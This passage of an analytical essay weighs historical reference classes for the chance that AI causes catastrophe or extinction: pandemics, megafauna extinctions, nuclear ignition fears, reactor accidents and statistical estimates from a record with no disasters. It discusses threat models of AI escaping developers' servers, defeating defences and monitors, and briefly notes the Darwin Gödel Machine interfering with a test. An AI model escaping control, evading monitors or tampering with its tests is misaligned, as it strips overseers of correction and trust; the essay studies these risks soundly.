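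Even those five aren't fully independent, because the Spanish flu began during the First World War. Steinhardt stresses that many catastrophes had several causes. Famine had already weakened Europe's population when the Black Death arrived, and hunger and disease caused many of the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion. AI could contribute to a war or an epidemic without being its main cause, and a forecaster who counts only disasters that AI causes alone would miss that harm.

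### Why Steinhardt compares AI to epidemics and armies

Steinhardt looks for properties that AI shares with things that have caused catastrophes, as he defines them. He doesn't think being a new technology is enough to make AI dangerous, since people have invented a great many technologies and none has caused such a catastrophe.

In his view, anything that does harm worldwide must either start on a huge scale, as a change in climate does, or be able to spread. Diseases and invasive species spread by reproducing, often among victims with no defences against them. Armies and states spread by coordinating large numbers of people who want land, resources or power.

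Steinhardt thinks AI could spread both by copying itself and by adapting quickly to new data through training. Developers might also train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size, whereas people evolved to live in groups of about 150, and such systems may seek power. AI could also put people out of work and cause political unrest. His reasons for less concern are that earlier technologies have not caused a catastrophe and that AI could help with famine and climate change. Overall, he expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

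The 10 points are his own judgement and don't follow from the count. He drew his list of properties from catastrophes and extinctions, so it can't show how much each property raises the risk. To measure that, someone would also have to count the new viruses that died out and the armies that never killed 1% of humanity, and there have been far more of those. The list is more useful for telling AI systems apart. A model that can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there has much more in common with an epidemic than a model that can't leave its developer's servers does.

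### How 200,000 years of survival limit natural risk

Steinhardt's rule can't extend to extinction. With *r* at 100%, it gives a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction each year. At that rate, a species would have less than one chance in 10^17 of lasting 200,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least that long.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the same reasoning to limit the risk from all natural causes combined:

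1. Assume that the yearly risk of extinction, *μ*, stays constant. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then *e*^(−*μt*).
2. Set *t* at 200,000 years, a cautious age for our species.
3. Find the values of *μ* that would have made such long survival very unlikely.

If the natural risk of human extinction were 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

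The method doesn't require a list of hazards, so it covers undiscovered natural dangers too. The 10% is the chance of surviving so long at a given risk, not the chance that the risk is that high. The two would match only for someone who initially considered every rate equally plausible.

Other records are consistent with the bound. Fossil estimates of the extinction rate for mammal species go up to about 1 in 560,000 a year, and asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike the Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, at one every 17,000 years by one estimate, but most of them probably couldn't wipe out humanity. Steinhardt mentions a theory that the human population fell by 97% around the time of the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) says more recent evidence makes such a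 near-extinction unlikely.

### The selection effect in a record of survival

One objection to this method is that a selection effect could make a high natural risk look low, because nobody can observe their own extinction. If a species takes a long time to develop science, its scientists will find a long record of survival however dangerous the past was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test the objection by adding a second random event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own history. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years but need a million years to reach that moment. Almost all of them would die out first. The few that reached it would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a record of about that length. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high risk.

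In the simplest version, a species gains the ability to do science in a single chance step. Correcting for the selection effect raises the 1-in-14,000 bound by at most about 20%, and the 1-in-87,000 bound by less than a factor of two. The results are similar if the chance of that step rises over time or if the species needs a few steps in sequence.

The bound fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years. Every scientist would then find that humanity had survived at least that long, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it means chance can't affect the timing. They note that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. This shows that culture can develop at very different times, although dating fossils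 takes far more knowledge than making art. The mammal record is better evidence for the bound, because our existence didn't depend on whether most of those species survived.

### Hazards without a record

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over the whole period. At the 10% threshold, a survival record of *t* years makes any yearly risk above about 2.3/*t* unlikely. That limit is about 1 in 87,000 for a record of 200,000 years, and about 1 in 35 for a hazard that appeared eighty years ago. For a hazard that first appears next year, *t* is zero, so past survival puts no limit on the risk. An AI system that fully redesigns itself would be that kind of hazard, so the bound can't support the argument that humanity has survived everything else and will probably survive this too.

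Old hazards can also become more dangerous in modern conditions. Air travel, for example, could spread a natural disease that would once have stayed in one region. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the bound leaves out such interactions between old threats and the fragile systems people now depend on. The bound is still of some use, because anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also claim that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for our ancestors.

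In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff looks for a starting probability that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas, causes human extinction. One of his reference classes consists of threats that people have seriously proposed as causes of extinction and whose risk someone has estimated from data, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. The highest estimate in the class is 0.056% over fifty years.

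He thinks this class probably gives too low a figure for AGI, because an accident is unlikely to kill everyone, while a system pursuing a goal could keep hunting the survivors. The figure could instead be too high, because there is better evidence for the dangers in this class than for extinction by AI. He calls the document "a rough, non-academic exercise", and its figures are most useful for showing how each choice of cases changes the answer.

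### Large animals after humans arrived

Yudkowsky uses the history of humans and other apes to argue about speed, but it is also a precedent for harm. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as people spread across the world, the Earth lost about half of all mammal species heavier than 44 kilograms and two-thirds of the genera, according to *Historical and current distribution ranges and loss of mega-herbivores and carnivores*. Losses were heaviest among the largest plant-eaters. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review of the evidence, counts 57 species that weighed a tonne or more, of which 11 survived to AD 1000.

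Species that survived were often harmed too. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses DNA to reconstruct the past numbers of 139 surviving large species, and finds that 91% of them declined. It estimates that the total number of large animals fell by 92 to 95% over 50,000 years. A forecaster who uses this precedent only to estimate the risk of extinction will leave out most of the ways a newcomer can severely harm a species.

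Researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to people. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues compared losses country by country in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014) and found that their severity was strongly tied to human history. The review of the evidence also assigns humans the dominant role. Steinhardt follows an older review that attributes the overall pattern to humans but includes climate change as an influence on its timing and perhaps its size. If climate caused some of the extinctions, humans caused less than the full 50%.

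The losses also varied by region. According to figures Steinhardt takes from Wikipedia, 5% of mammal species over ten kilograms disappeared in sub-Saharan Africa and Arabia, compared with 66% in North America and 67% in Australia and its neighbouring islands. The usual explanation is that African animals had time to develop defences because they evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, whereas Australian animals had never met skilled hunters before humans arrived.

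### Why most new predators and diseases don't cause extinctions

New predators rarely wipe out their prey. Steinhardt's explanation is that prey evolve better defences as predators improve, and that predators starve when prey become scarce, which allows the prey to recover. An extinction usually requires a predator that arrives too suddenly for its prey to adapt and that has something else to eat. Humans met both conditions. They had tools and could plan a hunt together, which gave prey too little time to adapt, and they ate many kinds of plants and animals, so they could hunt one species to extinction without going hungry.

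A disease is similarly limited, because it can't spread if it kills all its hosts. It is more dangerous when it can also live in another species that it doesn't kill. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

Mammals that people have introduced to islands provide a larger sample than humans alone. Freitas-Groff uses a study of island birds to estimate that each new mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. New plant-eating mammals didn't raise it. His figure for the average invasive mammal, across all the species it threatens, is about 0.3%. These numbers may overstate the risk from newcomers in general, because island birds had few defences against predators and nobody studies the effects of animals that died soon after they arrived.

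These cases make it important to examine how much AI systems depend on people. Today's systems need people to make their chips, generate their electricity and repair their data centres. A system that harmed people badly enough would lose all three, as a predator that wipes out its prey loses its food. This dependence lowers the estimated risk from current AI, but it would no longer do so if machines could do this work themselves.

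### From 50% to 0.11%

Freitas-Groff's calculation shows how strongly the choice of reference class affects the result. He starts with the 50% of large-animal species that disappeared after humans arrived. He reasons that a class of "intelligent newcomers" may also include the other great apes, and he knows of no extinctions that they caused. Averaging the 50% over the eight living species of great ape, including humans, gives 6.25%. Averaging it over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He also repeats the calculation with genera, which are groups of related species.

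| What disappeared after humans arrived | Humans only | Average over great apes | Average over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-animal species | 50% | 6.25% (8 species) | 0.11% (450 species) |
| Large-animal genera | 67% | 16.8% (4 genera) | 0.93% (72 genera) |

All the figures in a row are based on the same extinctions and differ only in how many harmless relatives the class includes. Biologists drew the boundaries of those groups for reasons unrelated to AI.

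The division can be read as a probability. If a new AI system has a chance *p* of affecting people as humans affected large animals, and would otherwise be harmless, the estimate is *p* × 50%. Averaging over great apes sets *p* at 1 in 8, and averaging over primates sets it at 1 in 450. A forecaster can do better by estimating *p* directly from what the system can do. Humans differed from other apes in their tools, their ability to coordinate and the range of places where they could live. An AI agent that fixes software under supervision has little of this, so *p* should be very small. For a system that had gone through an intelligence explosion and could outperform people at technology and planning, 1 in 8 looks far too low.

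The 50% also depends on how prepared people are for AI. If they were as unprepared as Australian animals were for humans, the figure to multiply by *p* would be 67%. If they had as long to adapt as African animals did, it would be 5%. With *p* at 1 in 8, the estimate ranges from about 8% down to 0.6%. The speed of AI improvement therefore matters for harm as well, because gradual improvement would give people more time to build defences.

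Two further problems apply to the whole table. First, half of the species died out, but all of them faced the same newcomer, humans. The table therefore contains only one case for predicting what newcomers do, and the comparison is an analogy despite its percentage. Second, the losses took thousands of years. Freitas-Groff handles this by measuring time in two ways. If AI acts no faster than a biological species, the chance that it causes extinction within fifty years is close to zero. If time is measured by the amount of computation, he assumes that AI could fit the whole of human history into those fifty years. He gives the two assumptions equal weight, which is a guess about AI's speed that fossil evidence cannot test.

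Other human species might be a closer comparison, since they had tools and competed with us for the same food and shelter. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some of them to extinction. But there were too few of these species, and the causes of their disappearance are too uncertain, for us to estimate a usable extinction rate.

### Hazards that adapt to defences

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that surveys have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and that the chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. Asteroids don't change course when astronomers find them, so the surveys will remain useful for as long as the orbits are predictable. A self-modifying AI system, by contrast, might get around each new defence, which the Morris worm couldn't do. That possibility is a reason to raise a risk estimate based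 on asteroids and volcanoes.

Steinhardt's figures for epidemics and wars already include some adaptation, because viruses evolve blindly to escape immunity and enemy generals study each other's defences and plan around them. A forecaster who starts from those figures should therefore add less for an AI system's ability to adapt than one who starts from the record of natural disasters, or they will count the same danger twice. Experience with current systems can show how much to add. The increase should be larger if developers fix a failure and later models keep finding new ways to produce it.

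### A rival that its victims design

People decide how to train an AI system, can test it before release, and can delay it or shut it down, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans would be like. This control is the main reason to think that the species figures are too high for AI, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges it. He still leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because an AI could become far more intelligent in absolute terms than any species has been, especially through recursive self-improvement.

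Design can also increase the danger. Companies profit from making AI systems more capable and from connecting them to banks, laboratories and power grids, whereas rats got ashore without anyone trying to help them. Human design therefore lowers the risk estimate only to the extent that people can predict how the systems they build will behave and are willing to stop when a test goes badly.

Self-modification weakens this protection further because people design only the first system and, as Zittrain noted, later generations could differ greatly from it. The reduction for human design should therefore depend on how much of the work people still do. It could be large for a model whose training people planned and whose behaviour they tested, but it should be close to zero for one that earlier AI systems designed and nobody checked.

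## Nuclear weapons and other technologies judged dangerous before first use

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Leo Szilard read his remarks the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford had good reasons for his view. Physicists split atoms by firing particles at them, but most particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard imagined an element whose atoms would each release two neutrons when struck by one, so that the reaction would sustain itself. Physicists identified uranium as such an element at the end of the decade, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942.

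Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but a better one existed. Anyone who rules out recursive self-improvement because today's AI agents fail at whole research projects could be making the same mistake. We can't estimate from this story how often experts make this mistake, though. People retell it because Rutherford was wrong, and nobody has counted the energy schemes that physicists of the 1930s rightly rejected.

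Szilard's idea led to one of the first serious attempts to estimate the risk of a global disaster that had never happened. Later generations made similar estimates for nuclear reactors, genetic engineering and particle colliders. We now know how most of these estimates fared, so they are useful precedents for judging forecasts about AI that fully redesigns itself.

### Criticality and the self-improvement loop

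A chain reaction depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is 0.9, one fission leads to 0.9 more on average, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of ten. If *k* is 0.99, the total is a hundred. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction is critical and continues at a steady rate, as in a reactor running at constant power. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. In a bomb, *k* is close to 2 and each generation of fissions takes about ten billionths of a second. Eighty doublings, enough to split about a kilogram of uranium, take less than a millionth of a second.

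A self-improvement loop speeds up when *r* is above 1, a threshold similar to that of a chain reaction. But a chain reaction below its threshold dies out, while AI progress with *r* below 1 would continue at a falling percentage rate. Above the threshold, a chain reaction with a fixed *k* grows at a constant percentage rate, while the percentage rate of AI progress would itself rise.

The most useful part of the comparison is that people can control a reactor only because some neutrons arrive late. More than 99% of the neutrons from uranium fission appear at once, but about 0.65% appear seconds or even a minute later. Suppose *k* is 1.001 and each generation takes a ten-thousandth of a second. If every neutron appeared at once, the reaction would grow about 22,000-fold in a second. Because the reactor needs the late neutrons to bring *k* above 1, its power takes roughly a minute to triple,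 which leaves time to push in the control rods. If *k* rises above about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, too fast for anyone to push in the rods.

An AI loop also has fast steps, such as an agent rewriting its tools, and slow ones, such as building a chip factory. If the loop can accelerate only with new chips, it can't grow much faster than the chip supply, and people will have time to intervene. If the software steps are enough to accelerate it, people may not have that time. A forecaster should therefore estimate *r* twice, once for the whole loop and once for its fast steps alone.

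Fermi's team could measure *k* safely while it was still below the threshold. They built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the one that went critical, and on the final day they pulled out the last control rod in stages. After each stage the neutron count rose and levelled off, and the level showed how close they were to the threshold. Nobody has a comparable way to measure *r* for AI, and the existing estimates are too rough to replace one. A loop that redesigns the researcher could also change its own *r* as it runs. A reactor's *k* similarly changes with temperature. Heating lowers it in most designs, but in the Chernobyl reactor boiling water could raise it, which contributed to the explosion in 1986.

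### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb heated the air enough to start fusion, and the fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to discuss the problem with the physicist Arthur Compton. Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that it needed further experiments.

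Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, soon judged the danger very low. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test.

1. Suppose that something has already heated a region of air to a given temperature.
2. Calculate how fast fusing nitrogen nuclei would add energy. Each fusion releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).
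3. Calculate how fast the hot electrons would lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
4. Divide the loss by the gain to get a "safety factor". If it is above 1, the air cools faster than it burns and the fire goes out.

The factor was above 1 at every temperature. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the lowest value, about 1.6, which applies at temperatures just above 10 MeV. That is more than 100 billion degrees, far hotter than the air around a bomb, which Bethe (1946) put at roughly one million degrees in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The report also used the more dangerous assumption wherever its authors were unsure, for example by treating nitrogen nuclei as far more likely to fuse than they probably were.

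Bethe also used stars as a check that didn't depend on bombs. The centres of ordinary stars are much hotter than the air around a bomb, and they contain the same elements as air and water. Even there, carbon takes millions of years to react with hydrogen, which is about 10^14 times too slow for an explosion. Stars keep burning only because their heat takes so long to escape. Bethe admitted that astronomers' knowledge of the temperature inside stars was partly theoretical, so he treated this as supporting evidence.

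Later work has supported this conclusion. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion reactions, and according to Wiescher and Langanke, fusion proved less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

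But these measurements came years after Trinity. In July 1945 the scientists had a strong theoretical argument but no experimental data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The 1946 report still included a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended more work.

### Compton's "three in a million"

The number most often cited for this episode comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

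In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe called it far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In an earlier reply to a worried radiation physicist, Bethe had insisted that ignition was impossible and that probabilities did not apply.

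Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that he probably did say it and thought a risk of that size was barely acceptable in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant 6,900 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Forecasters can cite the three-in-a-million figure as one man's reported tolerance for risk, but it was neither the result of a calculation nor an agreed standard.

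Bethe's answer of "impossible" is also incomplete. If the physics was right, the chance of ignition was effectively zero, but somebody might have made an error or overlooked a reaction. Most of the remaining risk came from that possibility, which the calculation couldn't measure.

### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, American weapons scientists did overlook a reaction. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15.

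The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 turns into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and the tritium then fuses and releases energy. The designers assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in a hydrogen bomb explosion can also split lithium-7, which yields tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. Fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The Rongelap islanders waited about two days for evacuation.

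One correct calculation and one incorrect one do not show that such calculations fail half the time. The two cases are famous for opposite reasons, and the calculations had different purposes. The Bravo designers wanted a best estimate, so leaving out a reaction made their answer wrong. The ignition report only had to show that losses exceeded gains, and it deliberately overestimated the gains. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6 at 10 MeV, but it would have made no practical difference at the temperatures a bomb could actually reach.

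Safety estimates for AI deserve the same scrutiny. Someone who tests only the methods they thought of, then concludes that a system can't copy itself to outside computers, could be making an error like the one about lithium-7. The conclusion would be much stronger if the system also failed when testers gave it passwords, money and instructions it wouldn't normally have.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

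Nuclear power provides a rarer kind of evidence, because engineers published a probability in advance and reactors have since run long enough to test it. The Reactor Safety Study, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the American nuclear regulator, appeared in 1975. His team examined two reactors in detail. They drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works, and fault trees, which trace the ways a safety system could fail. By multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding the branches that ended in a melted core, they arrived at about 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. (One reactor running for one year is a reactor-year.)

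The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about one core melt. Three accidents have severely damaged the cores of large power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the study's rate were correct, the chance of three or more such accidents would be about 8%. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five, or 1 per 4,000 reactor-years, but one tsunami caused all three of those failures. Including early experimental and small reactors would raise the rate further.

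The study covered American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The United States has had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, which would happen about one time in five even if the study was right. The 1975 figure was therefore probably several times too low, but nowhere near a hundred times. That is a respectable result for a number calculated before any large power reactor had melted down.

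The biggest weakness of the method is its treatment of failures that share a cause. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and that the main and backup cooling systems each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three coincide once in 10 million years. But if whatever disables the main system always disables the backup too, they coincide once in 100,000 years. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators together. Official reviewers had warned in 1978 that the study understated its uncertainty. Its total risk estimate was too low, but its list of ways to fail was useful because it identified small leaks and operator error as important dangers, and both played a part at Three Mile Island.

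AI companies could draw similar trees, with branches for a system that tries to escape, a monitor that misses it and a shutdown that fails. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review methods from the nuclear industry, aviation, finance and biological laboratories. They suspect that fault and event trees alone are too simple for catastrophic AI risk, which also depends on economic and political interactions. Shared causes are a particular problem if a company uses one copy of an AI model to monitor another, because both copies are likely to have the same flaws. A forecaster who multiplies the two copies' failure rates as if the failures were independent could be wrong by much more than the reactor study was.

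### Two alarms with no disaster

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape and spread. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. In 1976 the American government issued binding rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as tests and experience revealed no special danger.

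Ordinary gene-splicing was probably never very dangerous. Laboratories around the world now do such experiments routinely, under much looser rules than in the early years, and have caused no known epidemic. Precautions may have prevented some accidents early on, when nobody knew how dangerous the work was, but they can't explain the decades since, and luck is a poor explanation for so many uneventful experiments. This doesn't make the pause a mistake, since it was short and researchers used the time to find out how dangerous the work was. It also doesn't mean that biologists can safely try to make a virus more contagious, which is a different class of experiment.

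Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000, some people feared that the collisions might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists replied that theory made such particles very unlikely. They added that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or converting stars at any noticeable rate.

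Two groups used the second argument to set upper limits on the risk. Wit Busza and three colleagues relied on the survival of the Moon, and their revised limits for ten years of experiments ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on their assumptions. Arnon Dar and two colleagues relied on the rate of exploding stars, and their main limit was 1 in 50 million. Kent disputed that these limits were reassuring by themselves. With six billion people alive, a limit of 1 in 50 million allows for an average of 120 deaths, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows for 60,000. He argued, by comparison with official policy on radiation, that the risk should be no higher than about 1 in 10^15 a year.

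Dar's group had also written that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million, so their limit was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. Busza's group had described even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them. Kent stresses that an upper limit shows only how much risk the evidence can rule out, and isn't an estimate of the true risk, which could be zero.

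The laboratory ran its experiments as planned, so precautions don't explain the safe outcome. Our own survival doesn't rule out luck, because of the selection effect. But if the risk had been substantial, stars elsewhere would have changed whether or not anyone on Earth survived, and they didn't. Together with the theory, this makes a very low risk by far the best explanation. The scientists were right that the danger was very low, though they misjudged how much their numbers proved.

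A forecaster can't average these two alarms with Castle Bravo and the reactor accidents to find out how often warnings come true, because the well-known cases are either spectacular failures or false alarms.

### What made these risks calculable

The ignition question was answerable largely because physicists already knew the relevant laws. They understood how strongly nuclei repel each other and how fast hot electrons radiate, and these laws hold for every bomb. AI has some regularities, and Makrehchi (2025) notes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that simple scaling models still predict performance with reasonable accuracy. He proposes watching for their failure across many areas at once as a sign that AI has left the usual path of technological change. But scaling models are curves fitted to past results. They predict test scores better than they predict what a system will do with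 its abilities, and no known law predicts which aims a system will have after it redesigns itself.

AI's main advantage over nuclear weapons here is that it can be tested on a small scale. Developers can train a small model before a large one and run either thousands of times in an isolated environment, which nobody could do with a hydrogen bomb. However, small tests mislead when something new happens only at full scale. Lithium-7 barely reacts with slow neutrons, but it did react with the fast neutrons in a hydrogen bomb. A model's ability to escape a test environment might likewise appear only in larger versions. A capable system can also interfere with a test, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

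Stars and cosmic rays provided an independent check because processes like those in the experiments had already occurred naturally, many times and under harsher conditions. Such a check is the hardest thing to replace for self-modifying AI, which has no comparable natural precedent. Reviews such as METR's are independent of the company's judgement, but they depend on the company's data and can cover only models that exist.

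Kent recommends that people agree on an acceptable level of risk in advance, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate. This safeguard doesn't require any physics, and AI companies and governments could adopt it now. Agreeing on the limit in advance would stop a company from deciding that a risk was acceptable only after learning how large it was, though it wouldn't make the risk estimate more accurate.

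### The nuclear analogy in research on governing AI

Most writers who compare AI with nuclear technology aim to advise governments rather than calculate a probability. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 English-language articles and reports that make this comparison. Hatz found them by searching academic databases and the web, then following up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz excluded works that didn't examine a nuclear case in enough depth or that made no recommendations for AI.

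The 43 works cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety rules within countries. Hatz finds that they use the analogy in three main ways:

- They borrow concepts such as deterrence. Hendrycks and his co-authors adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI.
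- They look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing an attempt to preserve American dominance.
- They use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments can take bold ideas seriously, at least for a few years after a shock.

The works also list many limits to the analogy. AI is software and easy to copy, whereas bombs need rare materials. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and inspectors would find it hard to verify what a rival is doing. No event has united opinion about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Some authors add that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can know how it would have gone under other policies.

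Hatz argues that such differences don't make the analogy useless, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. That is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas. The review can't show how well the analogy works for prediction, because Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to draw lessons and didn't test those lessons against later events.

Some findings could still change parts of a risk forecast. Ord found that Soviet spies defeated the security of the Manhattan Project, and he expects important AI ideas to leak at a similar rate. If he is right, a leading AI company can't count on a long pause for safety work before rivals catch up. Stafford and colleagues modeled technology races and found that spending on safety can increase overall risk if it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

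Sabotage between states could interrupt an intelligence explosion, so it matters for the question of speed. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists because data centres are relatively easy to attack. They point out that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. Forecasters should therefore give some weight to the possibility that states will threaten to stop a rival's AI project and then let it continue.

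### Nuclear metaphors in 2026

The analogy remained common in 2026, as AI companies debated whether to slow down. The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compared the United States and China, and rival AI companies, to Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. All would be safer if they slowed down together, but each fears the others will cheat.

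Kluth thinks this image may be too optimistic because, although rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can learn to cooperate, AI is changing too fast for that. He prefers one from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two enemies hold matches in a room full of petrol. Neither wants a fire, but either could start one by accident. Kluth extends the image by comparing AI agents that build their successors to matches that make new matches.

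He also notes that the Cold War comparisons are limited because they all involve people deciding what to do with a technology that has no aims of its own. An AI system might make such decisions itself, and might not share the human wish to avoid catastrophe. Deterrence works by frightening whoever controls the weapon, so it could restrain a government or company tempted to race ahead, but there is no nuclear precedent for whether it would restrain an AI system that had escaped the control of both.

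## Turning comparison cases into a probability

No invention has wiped out humanity, although people have feared that several would. Dividing the number of extinctions by the number of dangerous inventions gives a risk of zero. The same calculation would have given zero after the first dangerous invention, when nobody had grounds for such confidence. Forecasters need a better way to estimate a probability from a record with no extinctions, and a way to combine that estimate with those from other reference classes.

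### Estimating a risk that has never happened

Let *n* be the number of past inventions that people could reasonably have feared would end humanity, and let *p* be the unknown chance that an invention of this kind does so. For a record with no disasters, statisticians have two standard estimates of *p* and a way to put an upper bound on it.

- Laplace's rule, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* harmless inventions, the chance that the next one is fatal is 1/(*n*+2). This is the same as adding two imaginary inventions to the record, one fatal and one harmless.
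- The Jeffreys estimate starts with more weight on values of *p* close to 0 or 1. It gives 0.5/(*n*+1), which is like adding half a fatal invention and half a harmless one.
- The 95% upper bound uses the fact that *n* inventions in a row would all be harmless with probability (1−*p*)^*n*. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is 1−0.05^(1/*n*), so any higher value would make the clean record quite surprising.

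| Method | 10 inventions | 80 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys estimate | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 95% upper bound | 26% | 3.7% |

Both columns could describe the same history, because the same events can be grouped into fewer or more cases. Freitas-Groff had this problem with inventions. His fifty-year estimates imply that he counted threatening inventions in two ways, as about nine broad categories and as about 81 separate inventions. With the Jeffreys formula, the categories give a 5% chance of extinction and the separate inventions give 0.6%. The better count depends on how independent the cases are.

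The starting assumption matters just as much. Both formulas imply that the first dangerous invention in history had a 50% chance of killing everyone, which hardly anyone would have believed at the time. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 and updated in the same way as Laplace would reach 1 in 1,010 after ten harmless inventions and 1 in 1,080 after eighty, so the record would barely change their estimate. Two forecasters who agree on every historical fact may report 8% and 0.1% because they started from different assumptions.

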